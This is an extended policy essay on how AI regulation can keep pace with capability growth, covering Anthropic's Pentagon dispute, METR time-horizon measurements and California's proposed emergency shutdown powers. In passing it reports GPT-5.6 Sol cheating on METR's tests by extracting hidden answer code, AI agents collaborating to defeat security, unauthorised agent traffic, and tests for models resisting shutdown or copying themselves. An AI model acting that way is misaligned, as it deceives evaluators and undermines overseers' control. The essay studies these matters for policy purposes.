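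Either side could have acted on its views by ending the contract, as any dissatisfied customer or supplier may. The label went further because it could stop other military contractors from using Anthropic's models in their work for the Pentagon. Suppose the contract brings Anthropic $100 million a year, and defence contractors spend another $1 billion a year on its models. If Anthropic refuses and loses only the contract, it loses $100 million. If the label also halves the contractors' spending, it loses $600 million. The Pentagon's need for the models is the same in both cases, so the extra pressure works like the doctors' threat of a boycott.

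OpenAI's quick agreement makes the label harder to defend, since the Pentagon evidently had another supplier. Hegseth could still argue that a contractor relying on Anthropic might indirectly bring Anthropic's restrictions into military work. A rule against such restrictions in military software would have addressed that worry and applied to every company.

Anthropic sued in two courts in March because the government had relied on two statutes. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked Trump's instruction and one of the designations, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. In August, Conner wrote that the administration was still fighting for the label in the federal courts.

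Of these arrangements, only the Pentagon's contract came with ordinary legal remedies. But it protected Anthropic very little, because most of the government's pressure came from outside the contract. The company's best argument in court has been about free speech, and it could have made that argument without a contract.

### Promises that companies can rewrite

Companies have also made promises without first being threatened. In July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made commitments to the Biden administration that included testing models with outside experts and protecting model weights from theft. Nine more joined later. *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), which sets out the commitments, calls them "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

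In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies on how well they had kept these commitments, judging by what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of them may have had good security that they preferred not to describe, but a promise is of little use to the public if nobody can check whether the company kept it.

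Anthropic's pledge to pause is a more direct test of whether a company will keep a promise that becomes expensive. In 2023 the company promised to stop training more capable models if its safeguards didn't keep up with them. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

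Anthropic's reason for the change was that if one careful company stops and the others continue, the most capable models will come from companies that care less about safety, and the world may be no safer. The engineers Michael Davis describes could reasonably refuse an unsafe job because other engineers followed the same code, but Anthropic had no such assurance. Still, the new condition will seldom apply in a close race, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners. The company also judges for itself whether it is ahead.

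Anthropic could change its original pledge without anyone's agreement because nobody had given it anything in return. In that respect the pledge was not a bargain, and customers or employees who had relied on it had no claim when Anthropic dropped it.

Statutes can make such promises somewhat firmer. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) used 65 criteria adapted from other dangerous industries to score the safety frameworks that twelve companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. They observe that new laws increasingly rely on these frameworks to hold companies to account. California's SB 53, for example, lets the state penalise a large developer that breaks its own framework. The developer can still weaken the framework, but it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

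| Arrangement | Consent | Published terms | Duties on both sides | Remedy for breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 commitments | Yes | Yes | Companies only | Bad publicity |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | Anthropic alone | Yes | Anthropic only | Bad publicity |
| Pentagon contract | Yes | In part | Yes | Courts |
| "Supply chain risk" label | No | The statutes | Anthropic and military contractors only | Courts |
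| Export controls | No | The general law, but not the criteria | Anthropic only | Very limited court review |
| GPT-5.6 preview | Doubtful | OpenAI's announcement only | OpenAI only, as far as anyone has disclosed | None that OpenAI is likely to use |
| August framework | In form | No | Unknown | No enforceable rights under the order |
| White House Accord | Yes | Yes | Companies only | Bad publicity, perhaps a deception claim |

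The administration could change one entry in this table without Congress by publishing everything in the August framework except the classified test. Remedies are harder to establish this way, because a new executive order can withdraw any rights an earlier one granted. A developer that wants a dependable right to challenge a refusal needs a statute, even if it would prefer no licensing at all.

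## How fast capability changes and how fast terms change

A statute gives a developer firmer rights than an executive order, but it takes longer to pass, and the models that prompted it may be out of use by the time it applies. Writers on technology law call this the pacing problem. Technology Liberation Front (2018), a blog that mostly favours lighter regulation, defines it as the idea that innovation is leaving laws and regulations further behind.

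The pacing problem is the claim that law falls further and further behind technology, because technology speeds up while legislatures, agencies and courts do not. The American legal scholar Gary Marchant and his co-authors made this argument well known around 2011. Its claim about law is doubtful. Congress took eight months to deal with auditors, while Britain took nearly fourteen years to deal with doctors, so the speed of legal change seems to depend heavily on politics.

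David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described a related difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can easily change how the technology develops but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission in the early days of the motor car, which thought the worst problem was the dust cars raised from untarred roads.

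Faster lawmaking would solve the pacing problem but not Collingridge's dilemma, because a government that acts quickly does so when it knows least about the technology. If California's governor had signed the 2024 bill that relied on a training threshold, the state would have adopted that threshold in the same month that o1-mini exposed the threshold's weakness. Waiting is also risky, since nobody can recall a model that a million people have already downloaded.

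### Four ways for a law to fall behind

Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, objects to the usual metaphor of a race between law and technology, which treats both as if they had measurable positions on a track. She identifies four different problems that the metaphor is used to describe.

A new technology sometimes needs a law of its own, as railways did. In other cases, it is unclear how existing law applies. In vitro fertilisation allowed one woman to supply the egg and another to give birth, so a rule that gave custody to a child's "mother" no longer had a clear meaning. A rule can also cover too much or too little for its purpose. A ban on vehicles in a park would keep out an imaginary silent, harmless bubble car, but might not stop a noisy hover car from flying overhead. Finally, a rule can rest on a premise that is no longer true.

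London's taxi trade had all four problems within a few years. Parliament had no law designed for booking apps, and nobody knew whether a phone could count as a taximeter until the High Court decided. The drivers' exclusive right to be hailed was too narrow to protect their trade, and satellite navigation undermined the reason for making them memorise the streets.

These problems need different solutions. A court can settle what counts as a taximeter, but only Parliament or a regulator can write rules for apps or drop the street-knowledge test. Anyone who complains that the law lags behind AI should therefore say which problem they mean.

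General legal rules often cover new technology, including many AI products, without being changed. Bennett Moses recalls that Oliver Wendell Holmes made fun of a Vermont justice of the peace who couldn't decide a case about a butter churn because he had found no law of churns. A court held tugboat owners liable for lacking radios without relying on a radio statute, and American lawyers' existing duties already applied when ChatGPT began to invent cases. The law professor Fairfield goes further in *Runaway Technology*, arguing that law can keep up with technology and is often far ahead of it. This argument is more convincing for duties of care, which require whatever a careful person would do now, than for rules that contain a number.

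### Time horizons

The faster AI improves, the sooner a number goes out of date. The best-known measure of that improvement is the time horizon, which METR estimates by timing skilled people on software tasks and having a model attempt the same tasks. METR then fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. If the curve passes through 50 per cent at tasks that take people three hours, the model's 50 per cent time horizon is three hours, though the model itself may finish such a task in minutes.

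Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's time horizon estimates for several models: about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The increase from 4 minutes to 12 hours is a factor of 180, or about seven and a half doublings in 35 months, which is one every 4.7 months. METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

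The recent estimates are much less certain than the older ones. METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. The doubling time since GPT-5 was about eight months if the true figure was 5 hours, and about six weeks if it was 66. Lee therefore thought it impossible to say whether progress had sped up.

METR's original time-horizon series can't precisely measure horizons beyond about 16 hours because its test suite has too few hard tasks. To find where a model begins to fail, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model can't do. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks were meant to take people 16 hours or more. When Claude Mythos Preview reached that range, METR could say only that the model's time horizon was at least 16 hours.

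METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted runs with cheating. METR did not regard either figure as reliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November, used much longer and more open-ended tasks. It also reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two tasks that required judgement, designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff considered none of the models' evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people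 at scoring the arguments. But within a year the best recent models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, so they may be improving at this work as well, from a lower level.

### The distance between a test and a job

Even a reliable time horizon describes only tasks like those in the test. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's tasks are unrealistic. All of them can be scored by a computer, few penalize mistakes or require the model to conserve a scarce resource, and none requires it to work with others. METR listed these differences, but Witkin says it was less open about basing its results on a very small and biased sample of people. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of office workers.

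Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the test results with figures that companies have released about their own work. He estimates that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 times the Google figure and 33 times the OpenAI figure. Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled programmers who are new to a task, whereas a specialist may be up to ten times as fast. Naam attributes the remaining factor of three or four to the messiness of real work.

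He also argues that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the usual extrapolations predict. If he is right, a legislator who relied on METR's chart would overestimate both what AI can do at work and how quickly that is changing. However, an 80 per cent success rate matters more to an employer than to a hospital worried about being hacked, because a criminal with a hacking model can try a hundred times and needs to succeed only once.

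### An index that is still rising steadily

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together, so it can compare models that took different tests. Harder tests can still separate the best models when they get nearly everything right on an easy one, and the index has not hit a ceiling. By Epoch's estimate, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

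A point on this scale has no meaning by itself, and 14 points a year is a steady gain rather than a doubling. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that connects the two measures, which is that about five points went with one doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon among the models METR tested. At that rate, 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months and 16.4 points a doubling every 3.7 months, close to METR's figure of four months. The agreement is less impressive than it looks because both measures depend mostly on tasks that a computer can mark.

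### AI that speeds up AI research

A doubling time based on past data would be too long if AI had begun to speed up its own development. OpenAI and METR both published evidence on this in November 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent, which was higher than their March rate on the shorter tasks.

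Success rates varied widely around the average. Agents succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Staff may also have given agents different tasks as the agents improved. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that more research activity doesn't prove that science is moving faster.

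METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR's broader range, which allows for more kinds of error, was 1.3 to 3. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, mostly through its use as an assistant to human researchers.

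Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but that does not rule out spending on other things.

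Outsiders can't easily settle the question because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing the causes would show competitors how to go faster. That worry is reasonable, but without the evidence, legislators have to trust METR.

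The speed-up is also hard to see from outside. The blogger thezvi finds METR's conclusion convincing, but concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on three models that Anthropic has not released. A government that watched only public releases would learn of such a change months after the company did.

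### From trigger to working rule

The government's delay can be measured in months, from the event that prompted a rule to the date people had to obey it. The last two columns of the table show how much a quantity would grow over that delay if it doubled every four or every eight months.

| Rule | Trigger | Working rule | Delay in months | Growth, 4-month doubling | Growth, 8-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
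| Export controls on Mythos and Fable | Anthropic announces Mythos, April 2026 | Controls apply, June 2026 | 2 | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Enron's bankruptcy, December 2001 | Audit firms must register, October 2003 | 23 | 54 times | 7 times |
| California's SB 53 | Introduction of SB 1047, the bill the governor vetoed, February 2024 | SB 53 takes effect, January 2026 | 23 | 54 times | 7 times |
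| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Release of ChatGPT, November 2022 | Duties apply to new models, August 2025 | 32 | 256 times | 16 times |
| Revalidation of British doctors | General Medical Council's decision, February 1999 | First doctors revalidated, December 2012 | 166 | 3 trillion times | 1.8 million times |

The length of each delay depends heavily on the dates chosen. Counting only to the signing of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act would cut its delay from 23 months to eight. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators added the duties for general-purpose models later. The Commission could not fine the makers of those models until August 2026, 44 months after ChatGPT's release. Counting from the veto of SB 1047 instead of its introduction would cut California's delay from 23 months to 15.

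Some of this time was useful. After the veto, California's governor asked a group of experts for advice, and their report influenced SB 53. Collingridge would see such a delay as partly a way to gain knowledge. The export controls were quick because the Commerce Department could use an existing power without public consultation.

### What the doubling formula can tell us

The growth columns use the formula 2^(L/T), which gives the factor by which a quantity that doubles every T months grows over a delay of L months. With a doubling time of four months, a delay of 8 months allows two doublings, a factor of 4, and a delay of 24 months allows six, a factor of 64.

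The factor depends only on the ratio of the delay to the doubling time. Cutting the delay from 24 months to 12 would reduce the factor from 64 to 8, as would slowing the technology so that its doubling time rose from four months to eight. In this calculation, faster rule-making and the slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive called for in September would therefore have the same effect. If using AI in AI research cut the doubling time from four months to two, the factor for a 24-month delay would be 4,096.

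The formula assumes that the doubling continues, so it gives absurd results over long periods. Over the 166 months that revalidation took, a time horizon of one hour would grow to about 350 million years.

A factor of 64 also doesn't mean 64 times the risk. If the time horizon rises from one second to 64 seconds, nobody is in much more danger. A rise from one hour to 64 hours might let a model carry out an entire attack on a hospital without help, or the model might already have been able to at ten hours. The danger also depends on who can use the model, how well its safeguards work, and whether the hospital has patched its software.

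The factor is an equally poor guide to how outdated a rule is. SB 53's duty to report an incident within 15 days makes as much sense for a model with a 64-hour horizon as for one with a one-hour horizon, though officials might want to hear sooner. Conversely, a single discovery can suddenly undermine a rule. For example, the discovery behind o1-mini made training thresholds a worse guide to ability, regardless of the time horizon.

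### Three meanings of keeping pace

A more useful question is whether a rule still works. A rule can keep pace by still covering the right systems, still requiring adequate safeguards, or still being enforceable. SB 53's compute threshold, which applies the law to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, performs quite differently on each of these measures.

The compute threshold does badly on coverage, and it will probably get worse. Suppose developers need only a third as much computation each year to achieve the same capability. A model that takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train this year will take 4 × 10^25 next year, and a company that has trained nothing larger will fall outside the law. Chips also get cheaper, so another company may cross the threshold to build a model no better than last year's. The threshold can therefore become too narrow and too broad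 at the same time, which is Bennett Moses's third problem. For now, it still covers the largest developers because they keep training bigger models.

The threshold determines which developers must have safeguards, not whether those safeguards are adequate. SB 53 leaves their content to each developer's own safety framework, which a large developer must review at least once a year. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between yearly reviews. A framework written for a model that needs a person to check its work every hour may give little guidance for one that works unattended for a weekend. Careful developers will revise their frameworks sooner, as the law allows, but careless ones can wait for the yearly review.

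The compute threshold does best on enforcement. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins, from the number of chips and the length of the run. An official with access to the developer's records can check the figure afterwards without having to judge what the model can do.

A threshold based on ability would cover the right systems more reliably but would be much harder to enforce. If a law had applied to models with a time horizon above 24 hours, whether it covered GPT-5.6 Sol would have depended on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

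Anthropic has a threshold of this kind in its own policy. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company plans to have specific protections against theft, and monitoring of its internal AI development, in place by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In August it said it didn't believe its models had reached that point. METR's estimate of 1.9 is just below the threshold, but the interval around it extends well above, and Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. If the same threshold were in a statute, a court would have to decide whether Anthropic had crossed it, using evidence that the company has so far declined to publish.

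## Arrangements meant to revise terms faster

A legislature can decide in advance how a rule will be revised, even if it can't predict when the rule will go out of date. In *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation* (2010), Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen looked for American regulators who did this deliberately. They examined 32 health, safety and environmental programmes and found only five that both gathered new evidence about a risk and revised their rules in light of it.

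The low number is not very surprising, because an official who reopens a rule also restarts the argument over it, and a company that has already paid to comply may prefer the old rule to a better one.

### Reviews on a fixed date

Since 1977 American law has required the Environmental Protection Agency to review its limits on common air pollutants every five years. In 1997 the agency set its first limit on fine particles, largely because studies had linked them to early deaths. Industry disputed the studies, and Congress paid for more research. In 2000 an independent team that had reanalysed the original data reported much the same results. The agency tightened its limits on fine particles in 2006, 2012 and 2024.

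Even this programme often missed its deadlines, and review dates have little effect unless someone is willing to sue to enforce them. The agency had last revised its particle limits in 1987, and it finished the 1997 review only after the American Lung Association took it to court.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, from January 2027, whether to update the law's main definitions, including the compute threshold. Only the legislature can adopt the recommendations. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general change the definition of a large developer by regulation, which would probably have been quicker.

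The law's disclosure duties also produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" that closely resembles Collingridge's. It presents SB 53 as a way to reduce the dilemma, since what developers disclose can inform the next law. That would meet half of McCray's definition fairly well. The other half depends on legislators, who can ignore the department's advice every year without breaking any rule.

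### Laws that expire

A law with an expiry date ends unless the legislature renews it. In 1976 Colorado passed a "sunset" law under which its licensing boards would close unless legislators voted to keep them, and most other states soon passed something similar. Few boards closed for good. Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons later searched for occupations that a state had stopped licensing and found eight cases in about forty years. One was barbering in Alabama, which stopped licensing barbers in 1983 and started again in 2013. Barbers have far more reason to attend a hearing on their licence than their customers do.

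A useful law can also expire by accident. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown, even though Congress had not concluded that companies no longer needed the protection. Congress revived it in November.

Whoever benefits when a term expires gains bargaining power as the date approaches. A developer whose duty to report incidents expires in 2029 only has to block a new law, but if its protection from lawsuits expires that year, it has to persuade legislators that the protection is still worth having. It therefore seems better to put expiry dates on developers' privileges than on their duties.

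### Rules made by an agency

A legislature can also set a law's purpose and let an agency change the details. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The European Commission can change that number, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months.

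Agencies can be slow to issue rules. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, studied the workplace safety standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued between 1981 and 2010. The standards took more than seven years on average, and the slowest took 19. The agency had to consult the public and show that each standard was feasible for the industries it covered. It could also expect a lawsuit. Agencies can loosen rules as easily as they can tighten them, and American auditors have recently benefited from looser rules.

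### Duties triggered by a test

A law can set in advance the level of a measurement at which a new duty begins. American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if share prices fall 7 per cent in a day, which happened four times in March 2020. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, praise such halts because exchanges choose the level while people are calm.

In January 2016, China introduced a similar rule for halting stock trading, then dropped it within a week. Prices hit the limit on two of the first four trading days, apparently in part because investors rushed to sell before trading stopped. A developer might likewise rush to release a model before tests showed it was above a threshold, or test it half-heartedly.

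AI companies already use triggers in their own policies. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons, although it had not shown that the model could do so. When tests are poor, it is sensible to let doubt trigger safeguards, and a statute could require this.

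Computing power is still a popular trigger, despite its weaknesses. According to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause work on systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process was running, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. OpenAI's GPT-4 probably passed that level in 2023, so the bill would cover many models that are now quite ordinary.

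### Trial exemptions

In a trial exemption, a regulator suspends a rule for one company, watches the results, and then decides whether to change the rule for everyone. Utah's prescription trials work this way. Britain's financial regulator opened a similar "regulatory sandbox" in 2016, where new firms could test products on a limited number of customers. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found that firms raised about 15 per cent more capital after entering the sandbox. That is good evidence that investors liked the scheme, but it doesn't show that customers gained or that the regulator wrote better rules afterwards.

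Small trials also miss rare harms. Suppose a fault in Doctronic's software would seriously injure one patient in every 10,000 renewals. Doctors check the first 1,250 renewals in Utah's trial, and there is an 88 per cent chance that none of them would cause such an injury. A trial can therefore go well even if the product would injure many people once millions use it.

### Private regulators that compete

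In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments create a market for regulation. The government would decide what results it wanted, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident, and license private regulators that could achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire a licensed regulator of its choice and follow that regulator's rules. Ball's later scheme and the version that California adopted in SB 813 are similar but voluntary.

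Suppose one private regulator has people test each model for six weeks, and a rival develops an automated test that finds the same faults in three days. Companies will move to the rival. No legislature has to approve the new method, and private regulators can pay enough to attract engineers who might otherwise work for the companies. But a third regulator might offer a three-day test that finds almost nothing, and companies may prefer it. The government therefore still needs a good deal of expertise to tell the good test from the bad one.

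Europe has long let makers of medical devices choose among private certifiers. In 2012 journalists from the *British Medical Journal* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant with the same flaws as a recalled one, and found certifiers that seemed willing to approve it. Europe tightened its rules in 2017, and manufacturers then complained of long queues at the certifiers that still qualified.

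Hadfield and Clark's idea works best where the government can count bad results and withdraw a private regulator's licence before too many accumulate, as it could with fraudulent payments made by AI agents. For the worst dangers, such as epidemics, the government can't wait for results, so it would have to judge the private regulators' methods.

### Insurers

An insurer usually sells a policy for a year, so it can ask for new precautions at each renewal. After a wave of ransomware attacks around 2020, many insurers stopped selling cyber cover, without needing a new law, to companies whose staff could log in with only a password.

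But insurance also makes people less careful because somebody else pays for accidents, an effect economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only when an insurer's inspections, prices and conditions more than offset this effect. He cites insurers that funded safety research, and others that cut prices to win customers or rewarded box-ticking. He expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because a company's customers rarely punish it for those risks in advance.

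Suppose a new developer with $2 billion has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $50 billion. The developer can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is $20 million a year, while the total expected loss is $500 million. A $50 million precaution that halves the risk would reduce the total expected loss by $250 million, but the developer's by only $10 million. If the law made the developer insure the full $50 billion, taking the precaution would lower a fair premium from $500 million to $250 million, so the developer would take it.

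Trout doesn't expect the market to achieve this by itself, since ordinary policies tend to exclude catastrophes. He would require a few leading developers to buy catastrophe cover, preferably from a mutual insurer they owned together, and would bar each from using an insurer it owned alone. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a stake in the idea but didn't fund the research.

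A single specialised insurer wouldn't have to lower its standards to keep customers, but if it misjudged a danger, every developer would be following the same flawed standards. Some losses are also too large for any insurer to cover. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated the cost of covid-19 to the United States alone at about $16 trillion.

### California's emergency powers

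California has proposed a faster arrangement than any of these for the most urgent cases. In September 2026 Governor Newsom told state agencies to recommend changes to the state's AI laws. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) mentions apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI, and AI agents that worked together to defeat companies' security. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill Newsom vetoed two years earlier.

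The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared in November. Hadfield was one of its four expert advisers, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). SB 53 leaves most of the content of safety standards to each company. The report recommends that the state set minimum standards and that licensed verifiers check compliance throughout a model's training and use.

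The report also proposes an emergency shutdown order. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials could halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of it. The developer would have to obey at once, though it could ask a court to suspend the order. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that would work and lift it when the danger had passed. After every order, the state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate and update its safety guidance, which is roughly what McCray and his co-authors meant by planned adaptation.

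Under ARI's federal plan, an emergency halt would end after 72 hours unless the government persuaded a judge to extend it, while a halt under California's plan would continue unless the developer persuaded a judge to stop it. A developer that earned $20 billion a year from one model would lose about $55 million for each day a mistaken halt lasted. If the legislature adopts California's version, it should probably give courts a deadline of a few days to rule.

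Companies would have the first chance to contain a problem, and the state would step in if they failed or refused. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that companies would have to plan with their cloud providers how to stop training, disable agents and cut off access. Independent testers would regularly try out these plans and check whether a model could resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. A model already running on other people's servers would still be hard to disable, according to the report.

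The report also proposes cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, or 24 hours if a catastrophe is imminent. A shorter deadline helps only if the company knows it has had an incident. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from its agents in May 2026 but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. If the deadline had run from when they understood, the state would still have gone uninformed for about two months, even under a 48-hour rule. A duty to report unexplained activity would have helped more, though officials would receive a lot of false alarms.

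Finally, developers would have to disclose how much computing power they used to automate AI development, and the state could cap the practice if it risked a catastrophe. According to *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026), Anthropic asked Congress for a milder limit, an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model could help improve later ones. The wait would give evaluators time to examine the model, while a cap could still apply after they had finished. Both would face the same definition problem as ControlAI's ban.

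All of these new powers need legislation. California's legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). In a statement quoted by CalMatters, he singled out incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". An ordinary bill that California passes in 2027 takes effect in January 2028. An urgency bill can take effect as soon as the governor signs it, but it needs a two-thirds vote in each house.

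### A dangerous model in March

Suppose a state uses a simulated hospital network to test whether models can carry out attacks without help. The state considers a model dangerous if it succeeds in at least 20 of 100 attempts. At the yearly review on 1 January 2027, the best model succeeds 8 times. On 1 March, a developer finds that the new model it plans to release on 15 March succeeds 26 times.

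If the state relies on scheduled reviews, the developer may go ahead. Officials describe the problem in their January 2028 report, the legislature passes a bill that autumn, and the new rule takes effect in January 2029, 22 months after the test. Legislators could shorten this delay by treating the bill as urgent.

Now suppose the law already says that a model with a score of 20 or more may go only to approved customers until outsiders have tested its safeguards. The duty applies on 1 March without any official having to act. But the score depends on the tools the developer gives the model, and with worse ones it might have succeeded only 17 times and escaped the rule. The score also depends on luck, because a model that succeeds 17 per cent of the time in the long run will still score 20 or more in about a quarter of such tests. The state could reduce both problems by requiring outsiders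 to repeat the test for any model that scored above 10.

If the state has instead given an agency the shutdown power California proposed, the agency may not learn about the model in time, because a high test score does not count as an incident. Suppose the developer releases the model on 15 March and a criminal uses it to shut down a hospital on 20 March. The developer finds out the next day and reports it on 23 March, and the agency orders the model offline that afternoon. The order comes too late for that hospital but may protect others. It also cuts off customers who were using the model to repair their own software, and it achieves little if the developer published the weights on 15 March.

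The test-based duty can therefore apply before anyone is hurt, but it doesn't cover dangers that the test doesn't measure. The shutdown order can deal with a danger nobody thought to test for, though usually only after something has gone wrong. A state has good reason to want both, and to check in its yearly review whether 20 is still the right number.

### Speed and consent

Faster arrangements usually give one person or body more discretion and everyone else less warning and less say. The timings in this table are rough, and those for private regulators are largely a guess because nobody has tried the full scheme.

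| Device | How fast the terms can change | Whose agreement the change needs | Warning to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | A year or more | The legislature's | Long |
| Expiry date | On a fixed day | Nobody's, if the law is to lapse | Years, though renewal is uncertain |
| Agency rule | Months to many years | The agency's, after consultation | Months |
| Duty triggered by a test | At once | The legislature's, in advance | The rule is known but not the date |
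| Trial exemption | Weeks or months | The regulator's and the company's | Full |
| Private regulator | Perhaps weeks | The private regulator's | Depends on the contract |
| Insurer | Usually at yearly renewal | The insurer's and the developer's | Weeks |
| Emergency shutdown order | Hours | An official's, with a court able to intervene later | Almost none |

The test-based duty is the main exception. It can take effect immediately, even though the legislature debated it in public and developers knew about it for years. However, it is inflexible, because it applies even when the number it depends on is no longer very informative.

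Trials and insurance policies are fairly quick to arrange, but only the parties to the deal consent to them. Utah and Doctronic agreed on their terms without asking the medical board or the patients. An insurer and a developer could just as easily agree to drop a precaution that mainly protects strangers.

The export controls of June 2026 were fast but involved very little consent. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, note that officials lifted the restrictions on both Anthropic and OpenAI within weeks, after informal negotiations. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this approach "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary agency rules. Secrecy also makes quick decisions hard to learn from. If a company changed a model's safeguards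 to win its release, other developers can't copy the change unless someone tells them what it was.

Ramzanali and Lenhart propose that Congress create an expert agency for the technology industry. Congress could give the agency an emergency power like the one Conner suggests for the president, subject to disclosure and court review. The developer would get no more warning, but the public would learn why the terms had changed.

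### Publication, then contract, then law

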